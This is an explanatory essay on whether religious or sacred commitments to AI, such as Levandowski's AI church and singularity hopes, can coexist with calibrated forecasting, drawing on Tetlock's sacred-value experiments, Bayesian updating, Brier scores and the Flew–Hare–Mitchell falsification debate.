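# Can religious or sacred commitments to AI coexist with calibrated reasoning about its risks and future?

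## Sacred commitments to AI and what calibration asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) attracted religious belief, and beliefs that look religious, well before today's systems existed. A few people have set out to worship a future AI. Others give it a place in God's plan, or in the plans of God's enemies, and some hold hopes or fears about it that involve no god but serve some of the purposes of a faith. Many of these people also make predictions, for example that machines will pass human intelligence by a certain year, or that the result will be the end of disease or of humanity. The usual standard for judging such predictions is calibration, the match between the probabilities a person gives to events and how often those events happen. Whether someone can hold an AI future sacred and still be well calibrated about it depends a good deal on what "sacred" means and on what exactly the person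 holds sacred.

### What makes a commitment sacred

The most useful definition of a sacred value here comes from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). It is a value that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. They refuse on moral grounds, because the weighing itself is the offence. Apples and oranges are also hard to compare, but shoppers compare them without shame, whereas a parent who names any price for a child has already failed as a parent.

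Sacred values don't have to be religious. Tetlock and colleagues list racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy alongside faith in God. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, the cognitive scientist Sloman says he wants governments to require that all new cars be electric, and admits that he no longer considers the other material consequences. He thinks sacred values are attractive because they save effort. A house-buyer has to decide how many minutes of commuting an extra room is worth, while a teetotaller never has to decide how much to drink.

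A sacred commitment to AI is a commitment to some AI outcome that a person holds in this way, with or without a god. Religious vocabulary is not enough to show such a commitment. Fauria (2025) reports in *AI apocalypse?* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and now warns of its dangers, told the Associated Press that the technology "really is godlike". Hinton was describing AI's power, and he can still weigh its dangers against other concerns. Solemn declarations are not enough either. Tetlock and colleagues caution that a community professes to give its sacred values infinite weight, but its members' actual choices may contradict this.

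### Worship, providence, threat and secular faith

The most literal commitment is worship. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered a church named Way of the Future in California in 2015. Its mission, which The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* quotes from the filing, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to better society through worship of it. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god who causes hurricanes, and asked what else anyone would call it. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* points out that "realization" could mean either discovering a Godhead that already exists or building one. The creed contains a prediction about engineering only if it means building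 one.

The church barely existed as an organisation. It reported no activities, assets or spending to the US tax authority between 2015 and 2017, and at the start of 2017 it had no place of worship, liturgy or website. Levandowski wrote its bylaws that May, the day after Uber, then his employer, threatened to fire him for refusing to cooperate in a lawsuit over confidential Google files. The bylaws made him leader until he resigned or died. State and federal records date the church's dissolution to the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), while Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, dates it to February 2021, when the news came out (*Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*). The church's money, about $175,000, went to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation.

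Levandowski said at the time that he still believed in the premises, and in November 2023 he announced a relaunch with "a couple thousand people". The Revealer's reporter looked for them and found a Reddit group of 342 members with no clear link to Levandowski. Way of the Future shows that someone was willing to write the worship of AI into a legal document, but it provides very little evidence about how worshippers of AI reason. Later faiths centred on chatbots offer more to study.

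The idea that technology has a part in God's plan is older. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, taught that evolution is drawing minds together towards a final unity in Christ, which he called the Omega Point. Machines were marginal to his account, but later believers used it to fit technology into the history of salvation. Christian transhumanists hold that using technology to pass beyond present human limits can be part of God's renewal of creation. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon put it more bluntly when Epstein spoke with him about the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. "In my mind they're the same thing," Cannon said. This position is riskier than Teilhard's, at least for the doctrine, because if the two are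 the same, there can be no resurrection without a singularity.

Other believers see a religious threat, but they disagree about where it lies. The investor Peter Thiel has lectured in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville on the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy. Fauria summarised his view as that AI could help to bring about the Antichrist. Tuddenham (2026) gives a fuller and nearly opposite account in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, in which Thiel's Antichrist halts technological progress and promotes a one-world government, and the people who want to regulate AI help him. In 2026 the Baptist pastor Joseph Hutchinson preached on AI's place in the Book of Revelation to his congregation of about 150 in Orangeburg, South Carolina, and warned them that "AI wants to be God". But Mint's *AI has a god problem* also reports that Hutchinson hopes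 AI will find cures for illnesses and opposes slowing it down in case China gets ahead.

So one man fears regulators and the other fears AI itself, but neither wants to slow AI down. Christian belief alone does not even determine which question people ask about AI. In The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright calls speculation about the Antichrist "a very American question" and says that British Christians have almost none of the end-times theology behind it. Wright also worries about AI, but because he fears people will hand over responsibilities that God gave them.

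Secular hope can matter to people in a similar way. Fauria asked Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who has predicted since the 1990s that humans will merge with machines, whether AI was his religion. Kurzweil eventually said yes, and that his expectations about technology affect how he sees his life and work. Roko's Basilisk is a well-known case of secular dread. This thought experiment, from the online rationality forum LessWrong, imagines a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. Epstein calls this "AI hell". The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of it and said it had psychologically harmed some readers. That is evidence that a few people were distressed, but much weaker evidence that they held a creed. Epstein anticipates the reply that many who entertain such scenarios are half joking.

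### Credence and evidence

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim thinks it is more than twice as likely to be true as false. A single outcome cannot show whether that number is right, so calibration is a property of many judgements together. If a person is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which they give a credence of 0.7 turn out to be true.

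A sensible place to start is the base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but a sacred commitment can make even this step difficult. Tetlock and colleagues use the term "forbidden base rate" for a statistic that a careful reasoner would use but that deeply offends a religious or political community. They went on to test such reactions in experiments. For someone who awaits the singularity as a redemption, the record of earlier redemptions that failed to arrive may well be a forbidden base rate.

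A person starts from the base rate and adjusts their credence as evidence comes in, and Bayes' theorem determines by how much. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, where a credence of 0.8 is 4 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however striking the evidence may feel.

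Hutchinson says that the more people predict doom from AI, the more others conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. But people worry aloud about powerful new technologies whether or not the end times are near. Wright recalls the widespread fear of nuclear annihilation in the 1950s, and the world is still here. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the worry should barely change anyone's belief about whether the end times are near.

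Better evidence comes from a signpost, an observable event, named in advance, that should raise or lower credence in a longer-range prediction. Suppose a woman with a credence of 0.8 in a singularity by 2045 names a milestone for 2030. She thinks the milestone is 90% likely to arrive on time if the singularity will happen by 2045 and 45% likely if it will not. If the milestone arrives on time, the likelihood ratio is 2, her odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, and her credence rises to about 0.89. If it does not, the ratio is 10% over 55%, or about 0.18, and her credence falls to about 0.42. The failure is a disconfirmation, which is evidence against a belief, most plainly a predicted event that does not happen on time.

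The drop is much bigger than the rise because she expected the milestone. Before 2030 she gives it an 81% chance, and her two possible later credences, weighted by their chances, average exactly the 0.8 she began with. This holds for any coherent set of probabilities, so if success would strengthen a belief, failure has to weaken it. A believer who reads fast progress as proof that the great event is near, and slow progress as a lull before it, has stopped using either as evidence.

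No disconfirming evidence can lower a credence of exactly 1, because its odds are infinite and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio above zero leaves them infinite. A sacred value has infinite importance, which is different from infinite odds because how much an outcome matters has no bearing on how likely it is. Much of the dispute is over whether people who treat an outcome as infinitely important can avoid becoming certain about it.

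### Ten milestones and a score

Forecasters most often grade stated probabilities after the event with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

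Suppose six of ten AI milestones happen by their deadlines. An enthusiast had given each milestone a 95% chance, while a more cautious forecaster had given each 60%.

| Stated probability | Penalty for each of the six that happened | Penalty for each of the four that did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

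The enthusiast scores better on every milestone that happened but much worse overall, because squaring penalizes confident misses heavily. She would have scored better by giving 50% each time. If someone gives the same probability *p* to every event, and a share *f* of them happens, the score equals *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². When six in ten happen, the first part is 0.24 whatever probability she gives. The second part is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero at 60% and 0.1225 at 95%.

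Similar algebra shows why honest reporting gives the best expected score. A person whose real credence is 0.6 should expect to score best by saying 60%. If he says 95% because his community expects a show of confidence, he should expect a worse score.

The 60% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because he could not tell the six milestones that happened from the four that didn't. Someone who gave 90% to the six and 10% to the four would score 0.01. Superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, stand out for this ability to tell events apart as well as for their calibration. Ten milestones is also a small sample. If they were independent, a forecaster whose 95% really meant 95% would see six or fewer come true only about once in a thousand times, so the enthusiast's record looks like strong evidence of overconfidence. But AI milestones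 tend to be correlated, and one shortage of computer chips could prevent four of them at once, so the enthusiast may have made one large mistake rather than four.

### A goal, a prediction or an authority

Whether a sacred commitment interferes with calibration depends heavily on what a person holds sacred. A sacred goal, such as that AI should go well for humanity, appears compatible with calibration because a goal is not a forecast and has no Brier score. Someone can refuse to trade human survival for any amount of profit and still put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, or at 60%, and revise that estimate next week.

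But a sacred goal can turn into a sacred policy. Sloman's sacred value grew out of a belief that humans are responsible for limiting climate change, and it became a particular policy on cars. In the same way, "AI should go well" can become "AI must stop" or "nobody may slow AI down", which both rest on predictions about what stopping or slowing AI would do. People who treat the policy as beyond discussion will, in practice, treat those predictions the same way. Thiel's lectures carry this risk, because a listener who believes AI regulation is the Antichrist's work is unlikely to ask whether a particular safety test would do more harm than good.

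A person may also hold a prediction sacred, such as the coming of the singularity or the tribulation. This conflicts directly with calibration, because a forecaster has to be able to lower the probability of an event, and lowering it for a sacred prediction counts as a betrayal. Vagueness can hide the conflict for a long time. Fauria notes that proponents of the singularity often disagree on how to define it. A prediction that nobody has clearly defined cannot fail on any particular date.

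A person may also hold an authority sacred, either a prophet or a machine. This may be the most dangerous of the three for calibration, because shielding one source from doubt can shield any number of its claims. The ordinary way to treat a source is to check how often it has been right and trust it accordingly. A follower who regards checking as disloyal has no way to find out that the source is wrong. Levandowski's bylaws, which provided for a leader for life, could have produced this kind of authority, and an AI system could become one without any church. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that attempts to ascribe "religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI models made him very uncomfortable, and called them a real safety issue. He was also criticising a competitor, but the worry is sound, because people who hand their judgement to a model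 also give up their means of noticing its mistakes.

Real commitments mix these. Cannon's hope is both a goal and a prediction, and a church with a living prophet may have all three. There are three main answers to whether such commitments can coexist with calibration. The first is that they cannot, because people who are forbidden to compare or doubt what they hold sacred will not weigh the evidence about it fairly. The second is that they can, provided that believers keep their faith separate from their probability estimates and change those estimates only in response to evidence. The third is that likeness to religion is the wrong test, because it doesn't show whether a belief about AI is well founded.

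## The case that sacredness blocks fair weighing of evidence

Calibrated reasoning about a hope requires steps such as comparing it with earlier hopes that failed, or imagining in some detail that it will fail too. On the incompatibility view, a community that holds the hope sacred treats those steps as wrong. An honest believer who is good at statistics may therefore never apply that skill to the belief that matters most to her.

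### How people protect a sacred value

Tetlock and colleagues proposed the sacred-value-protection model to explain this kind of refusal. Psychologists who study judgement usually picture people as amateur scientists trying to predict events or amateur economists trying to get the best deal. Either one should drop a belief that does not work. The model adds the amateur theologian, who tries to keep certain values pure and for whom stubbornness can be a virtue.

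Besides forbidden base rates, two other kinds of thought threaten such a person. A taboo trade-off sets something sacred against something ordinary, usually money. A heretical counterfactual is a what-if that makes a sacred story look like an accident. People who catch others thinking this way respond with moral outrage, which includes harsh judgements of character, anger, and a wish to punish the offender and anyone who tolerates the offender. People who have had such a thought themselves respond with moral cleansing, an act that reaffirms their loyalty. They feel tainted by entertaining the thought, even without accepting it, and the longer they entertain it, the more tainted they feel.

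People also judge others by how long they deliberate over a sacred value. Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to read about a hospital director deciding whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy. On an outrage scale from 1 to 7, a director who quickly chose to save the boy scored 1.5, while one who made the same choice after long thought scored 3.4. When the director had to choose between two dying children, long thought improved his reputation. So the participants objected to deliberating over a child's life versus money, not to deliberation in general. If a community judges doubts about an AI prophecy in the same way, a member who examines the prophecy carefully loses standing even if she ends up believing it.

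Such outrage also occurs outside questionnaires. Sloman describes work by the anthropologist Scott Atran, who found that offering Palestinians and Jews money to cooperate with each other made both groups angrier and more willing to use violence.

### Forbidden statistics and forbidden what-ifs

The other experiments come closer to forecasting, because they concern statistics and possibilities. In Experiment 3, 199 students read about an executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10% of the houses each year in three of the towns and under 1% in the other three. Some students read nothing about race, while others learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns 85% White. Tetlock and colleagues had already used a questionnaire to classify the students as racial liberals, moderates or conservatives.

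The students then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the executive should charge the same price everywhere. Liberals averaged about 4.8 when the scenario did not mention race and 6.6 when the high-risk towns were mostly Black, although the damage figures were identical in both versions. Conservatives did not shift in the opposite direction, as they would have if they had been looking for an excuse to charge Black residents more.

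In Experiment 4, 330 participants used the statistic before any of them learned of its connection to race. Playing insurance agents, they set a premium for a homeowner in a district where each house had a 1 in 100 chance of fire damage per year. The company's accountants had calculated a fair price of $1,000 there, compared with $100 in the safest district. Some participants then learned that 70% of the people in the risky district were Black, compared with 10% in the safest. Of the liberals, 27 out of 52 cut their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The average cut was $190 among liberals and $22 among everyone else. Liberals who learned of the racial difference after using the figures also expressed more interest in attending a rally for racial equality, and even in helping to search for a missing student. Their interest was just as strong when they had already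 had a chance to correct the price, as if correcting it was not enough to make up for having used the figures.

Experiment 5 involved 225 students. Tetlock and colleagues gave some of them what-ifs about the life of Jesus. One was that if Joseph had not believed the angel, Jesus would have grown up without a father and become a very different person. Another was that if Pontius Pilate had stuck to his first view that Jesus had done nothing wrong, Jesus would not have been crucified. These students rated how hard it was to imagine each premise, and then how hard it was to accept the consequence, assuming the premise were true. A control group judged the same reasoning without the religious content, for instance that a judge who finds no fault in a defendant is unlikely to convict.

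The most fundamentalist Christians averaged 7.4 out of 9 in their resistance to the religious what-ifs, compared with 5.4 in the next group. Their outrage averaged 5.4, compared with 3.3 among fundamentalists who read the secular versions. They were also the most likely to say they would do more for religious causes in the coming year. Yet fundamentalism made no difference to how students judged the secular versions. The fundamentalists could follow this kind of reasoning but declined to when it concerned their religion. One of them explained that God "foresaw and foreclosed these possibilities".

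That remark suggests a different explanation. Someone who already believes that God planned the life of Jesus has a reason to find the alternatives implausible, just as an engineer has a reason to find a perpetual motion machine implausible. The resistance alone therefore does not prove that a taboo caused it. The anger and the cleansing are harder to explain this way, because finding a claim implausible does not usually make people want to reaffirm their commitments.

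### The same taboos in AI forecasting

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying their results to it is an inference. Ignoring the forbidden base rate of failed prophecies can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a woman collects 100 predictions that the world would be transformed by a certain date and finds that none came true, so she starts with a 1% credence that the singularity will arrive by 2045. She then sees evidence that is ten times as probable if the singularity is coming by then as if it is not, and her credence rises to about 9%. Her neighbour finds the comparison with failed prophets insulting and starts at 50%, so the same evidence raises his credence to about 91%. Both updated correctly on the new evidence, and they disagree almost entirely because he refused to consider the failed predictions.

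He may have a good reason to reject the list. Unlike most prophecies, forecasts about machines can rest on measured trends, and a person who points this out is arguing about evidence. But if he is offended before he has looked for a reason, a taboo better explains his rejection.

The matching heretical counterfactual is "it could easily not happen" for someone who sees the singularity as the point of history, or "it could easily go well" for someone whose identity rests on coming doom. Refusing to consider this thought does subtler damage than refusing to consider a base rate, because estimating a likelihood ratio requires a person to imagine that the claim is false and ask how probable the evidence would be then. Investors might well still be pouring money into AI if the singularity were not coming by 2045, in which case the money is weak evidence that it is. Someone who refuses to imagine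 the claim being false can't make this comparison, so every encouraging headline looks like strong confirmation.

Taboo trade-offs affect credence less directly. People on either side may find it indecent to ask how many years of delay in curing diseases would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. That question is about value, not probability. But if a person gives an outcome infinite importance, its expected value is infinite whether its probability is 1% or 90%. The probability then doesn't affect the decision, so the person has no practical reason to estimate it accurately.

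### What near-certainty does to evidence

Even a believer who gives every piece of evidence its full weight may barely change their mind if they start out nearly certain. Evidence that is ten times more probable if a claim is false than if it is true divides the odds in favour of the claim by ten. This lowers a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) to about 0.47, but a credence of 0.999 (odds of 999 to 1) only to about 0.99. The table shows the effect of further independent evidence of the same strength.

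| Starting credence | After one piece | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person at 0.999 has broken no rule. She can truthfully say that she considered the evidence and is still 99% sure, and after one piece of evidence an observer would struggle to tell her from someone who is at 1 and will never move. Any complaint against her has to be about how she reached 0.999. To be calibrated at that level, she would have to be wrong about only one such claim in a thousand, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence about a technological event that has never happened.

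A believer who starts out less than certain can also hold on to her view by discounting the evidence against it. Suppose she gives her belief a probability of 0.9, then treats each piece of ten-to-one evidence against it as if it were only ten to nine, because the source is hostile or the test was unfair. After three pieces she is at about 0.87, when she should be at about 0.01. This may be the more common problem, because few people say they are certain, but anyone can find something wrong with a study, and each discount may look reasonable on its own.

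The arithmetic applies equally to secular and religious believers, and to sceptics who are 99.9% sure that machines will never match people. The incompatibility view adds a reason to expect sacred commitments to produce these extremes, because a community that treats doubt as disloyalty rewards members for sounding certain and for finding fault with contrary evidence.

### Beliefs that facts cannot reach

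People can also protect a belief by recasting it as a claim that can't be tested. In *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) argue that when part of a belief system is untestable, people can hold their beliefs with more conviction and attack opponents harder (the "offensive" function). They can also fall back on the untestable claims when facts threaten their beliefs (the "defensive" function). The paper reports two experiments on each function.

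In one experiment reported in *Why People "Fly from Facts"* (Campbell and Friesen, 2015), 103 people of moderate to high religiosity read either that science would never be able to test whether God exists or that it might one day do so. Highly religious participants professed stronger beliefs, for instance that God was looking out for them, if they had read that no test was possible. Neither group had received evidence against God, so the difference came from the prospect of a test alone. In a second experiment, researchers reminded about half of 179 Americans that much of President Obama's performance could be tested empirically. The reminder shrank the gap between his supporters' and opponents' ratings by about 40%.

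The third experiment, with 117 religious participants, tested whether people rely more on unfalsifiable reasons when facts threaten their beliefs. Fradera (2015), in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, reports that some participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, threatened religion. They then gave more weight to reasons such as the claim that a moral life would be impossible without God, and relatively less to historical and archaeological evidence. Campbell and Friesen add that only the highly religious reacted this way. In the fourth experiment, 174 supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read supposed findings about the children of same-sex couples. People on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings went against them, and a matter of fact when the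 findings favoured them.

People could plausibly make the same retreat over AI, though nobody in these experiments did. A believer in the singularity might hold both that it will arrive by 2045 and that the universe is moving towards ever greater intelligence. If the milestones slip, she can fall back on the second belief without ever deciding that she was wrong about the first. Someone who expects catastrophe can likewise move from defending that forecast to defending the principle that people should not build minds at all. The principle may be sincere and even correct, but the person is poorly calibrated if they still give the forecast its old probability after the evidence for it has gone.

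The second experiment is more encouraging than the incompatibility view implies. Political partisans have strong convictions, yet a simple reminder that facts bore on the question brought them noticeably closer together.

### Fate and forecasting accuracy

Most of this research measured anger, prices or reasons, but one line of work measured forecasting accuracy. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, linked his earlier studies of taboo to the superforecasters he had found in a large tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. He said superforecasters had less respect for taboos on thought. For example, when ordinary people are reminded how easily they might never have met their partner, they tend to become more convinced that they were meant to meet, while superforecasters readily accept that they might have married someone else.

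Tetlock's team tested this, as he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (extracts appear in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*). Forecasters rated statements such as "Everything happens for a reason" and "Events unfold according to God's plan", along with opposite ones such as "Nothing is inevitable", and their answers gave them a "fate score" from 1 to 9. American adults generally scored near the middle, regular forecasters lower, and superforecasters lowest. Forecasters with higher fate scores also tended to have worse Brier scores.

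This is probably the best evidence for the incompatibility view, since it uses real forecasts that were checked against what happened. But a fate score doesn't measure religion. Only one of the three quoted pro-fate statements mentions God, and a person could believe in God without believing that every event serves a purpose. The result is also a correlation, and people who are less comfortable with numbers may both think more in terms of fate and make worse forecasts.

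The problem extends to secular commitments. In his earlier study of about 28,000 predictions by political and economic experts, Tetlock found that those who organised their thinking around one big idea, whether socialism, free markets, environmental collapse or endless abundance, did no better than random guessing. When a prediction failed, these experts tended to say "Just wait." Even a superforecaster can resist new evidence on some subjects. Jean-Pierre Beugoms, a West Point graduate who prides himself on changing his mind quickly, admitted that on military questions he might spend "a few days in denial" first, though that is a short delay and he did change his mind.

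### Religion and judgements of AI

Studies of religion and attitudes to AI have produced conflicting results, and they mostly measure something other than calibration.

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, surveyed 1,409 American adults, nearly a third of whom expected the world to end within their lifetime. They asked participants how near the end was, whether humans or a divine force would cause it, how much control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then judged one of five kinds of global risk. One kind was technological risk, which included unregulated AI, according to Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026). People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw their assigned risk as more severe. People who expected a divine cause were less willing to support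 extreme action against the risk. The pattern held after controlling for conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

This fits the idea that a story about the end of the world affects how a person judges particular hazards. UBC Psychology's press release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* says that people who believed in a divine cause were less likely to support "preventive measures". But the measures Petrova describes include declaring martial law and spending a massive share of the national budget, and a well-calibrated person could oppose both. If the five groups were of equal size, only about 280 people would have judged technological risks. People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but were also more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers.

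A widely reported finding that religious thoughts make people more trusting of AI offers little support for the argument, because the effect vanished under close repetition. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, ran eight experiments with 2,462 participants on choices that ranged from food to mutual funds and dental procedures. They concluded that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible and makes them readier to consider a machine's recommendation. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments and found no reliable effect. FORRT's catalogue entry for the original study lists the replication as failed, with correlations of 0.03 or less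 in at least four of the five. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al.*, pointed to how closely participants had followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. That could explain the difference, and nobody has repeated the other three experiments.

Surveys link religiosity both to fear of AI and to asking it for moral advice. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that people who were more religious were also more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and more inclined to see it as a threat in a sample of 411 religious Americans. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 695 Americans in which those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. These findings are compatible, because a person can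 fear AI in general and still consult a chatbot.

Zheng and colleagues' results fit poorly with the incompatibility view, because they are not what one would expect if religion closed people off from outside judgement. Religious participants consulted AI more mainly because they sought more advice in general, including from the 13 sources in the survey that were neither religious nor artificial. They also described themselves as more open-minded on moral questions, although in the second study that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. Two scales of intellectual humility showed no relation to religiosity. However, people can easily describe themselves as open-minded, and asking for advice is different from changing one's mind.

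Religious conviction can also change. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,400 people in which reading about three advances in AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about three advances in other sciences. This is poor evidence that people weighed the question carefully, since a better translation program has little bearing on whether God exists, but it counts against the idea that believers have a credence of exactly 1.

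### Refusing a number without disputing it

The main weakness in the case comes from Experiment 3, in which Tetlock and colleagues also asked participants why the insurance executive should ignore the figures on risk. When the risky towns were mostly Black, liberals agreed more than the others with two moral reasons: that the company should not use the statistics even if they were true, and that it should not charge different prices even if that made more money. But they were no more likely than the others to say that the statistics were wrong, or that equal prices would pay off in the long run. As far as anyone can tell, they refused to act on the statistics while holding beliefs about how often houses burned that were as accurate as everyone else's.

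Experiment 4 has the same limitation, because people can lower a premium out of fairness without changing their estimate of risk. Sloman also describes a study by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, who exposed students to absolutist or practical rhetoric on issues such as gun ownership. The absolutist rhetoric made students more likely to say that the issue was too important for ordinary democratic bargaining, but it did not change their opinions. In both studies, sacredness affected what people were willing to do with a belief, and there is little sign that it changed the belief.

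The boundaries around sacred values can also move. Tetlock and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people softened their opposition to a market in human organs once they were convinced that it would save lives and that the poor would get help and would not have to sell out of desperation. These people took consequences into account. People may also apply sacred values selectively at times, when it suits them. In the 1990s, when critics accused the Clinton administration of auctioning nights in the White House's Lincoln Bedroom to donors, Tetlock says, Democrats were much readier than Republicans to accept the excuse that friends were doing favours for friends. This was inconsistent, but it shows that some sacred commitments are flexible.

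A defender of the incompatibility view can still reasonably reply that an insurer may depart from the risk when setting a price, for the sake of fairness, but a forecaster's only task is to estimate the risk. If she accepts that nearly all past prophecies failed and has no argument that hers is different, but leaves that record out of her estimate because using it would feel like betrayal, her estimate is wrong. To avoid this error, a believer would have to be able to state a probability without seeing it as an act of loyalty or disloyalty, and some accounts of faith allow this.

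## The case that faith and calibrated belief can be kept apart

The compatibility view starts from the observation that people often trust a friend while admitting that the friend might let them down. If faith is mainly about what people do and whom they stay loyal to, a believer can commit herself to an AI future and still give an honest probability that it will come. Philosophers of religion have developed this idea in the most detail, although they began with the more basic question of whether religious claims could turn out to be false at all.

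### The gardener, the lunatic and the stranger

The British philosophers Flew, Hare and Mitchell (1971) each told a story in *Theology & Falsification* about someone who would not give up a belief. Their exchange dates from the early 1950s. According to Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*, Flew's opening piece first appeared in an Oxford undergraduate journal and has been reprinted more than forty times.

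In Antony Flew's story, two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch, then put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but never detect anyone. The believer decides that the gardener must be invisible, and then that he must also be scentless and unable to feel electric shocks. The sceptic finally asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew thought that many religious claims lose their content this way, through "a thousand qualifications". To assert something is to deny its opposite, so a speaker who rules nothing out has asserted nothing. He asked the other two contributors what would have to happen for them to consider God's love or existence disproved.

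By the end of the story, the believer gives every possible observation a likelihood ratio of 1, so nothing anyone sees can be evidence for or against the gardener's existence. A believer in the singularity could reach the same position by first deciding that it will arrive quietly, and then deciding that it has already arrived in a form few people can recognise.

R. M. Hare conceded all this but denied that religious belief was that sort of claim. He described a lunatic who is convinced that all Oxford teachers want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the mildest ones they can find, but he takes their kindness for cunning. Hare called the lunatic's outlook a "blik". He thought everyone has bliks and that it matters a great deal to have sane ones. Hare trusted the steel in his car's steering not to break, and thought no number of safe journeys would restore this trust to a driver who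 had lost it.

This keeps faith out of conflict with probability, but only because a blik makes no claim about what will happen. But people act on their bliks. Hare says the dons have reason to feel uneasy about the lunatic, presumably because he may behave as if he expects an attack, and that expectation is a prediction. Someone who stops paying into a pension because she believes the singularity is coming has also made a forecast, even if she doesn't call it one.

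In Basil Mitchell's story, a partisan in an occupied country spends a night talking with a stranger, who says he commands the resistance and asks for trust whatever happens. The partisan believes him and promises to trust him. Afterwards he sometimes sees the stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. He keeps saying the stranger is on their side, but he admits that the uniform counts against this, and the conflict troubles him. Mitchell thought anyone who brushed it off would be thoughtless or insane. The partisan also trusts the stranger because of the character he saw in him that night, whereas Hare's lunatic has no reason for his belief.

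Mitchell's model is the one that matters for AI forecasts, because his partisan makes a claim that could be false, has evidence for it, and recognises evidence against it. The partisan's credence can therefore change. Mitchell gave no numbers, but suppose the partisan starts with a credence of 0.95 that the stranger is loyal, and each sighting in uniform is three times as likely if the stranger is a traitor as if he is loyal and working undercover. His credence should fall to 0.86 after one sighting, 0.68 after two and 0.41 after three. The partisan may have good reasons to keep his promise throughout, but he should report the lower credence after each sighting.

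The partisan is still a worrying example for a forecaster. He lets nothing count decisively against the stranger, and when his friends ask what the stranger would have to do to lose his trust, he refuses to answer. Mitchell accepted that such trust can become silly, but he didn't think anyone could say in advance when. People who never say what would change their minds find it easy to explain away each failure. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory about how much doubt a promise like the partisan's can reasonably survive, which could help him give his friends a better answer.

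### Faith as a commitment to act

Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, argues that faith in God and faith that a friend will keep a secret both involve taking a risk on a claim. The person does something that will turn out better than the alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false. She also prefers to commit herself now rather than look for more evidence and then decide. Suppose Ann and Erin are each 90% sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him a secret. Erin first asks someone else about Dan, hears that he is reliable, and then tells him one too. They started with the same credence and both told Dan a secret, but only Ann acted on faith.

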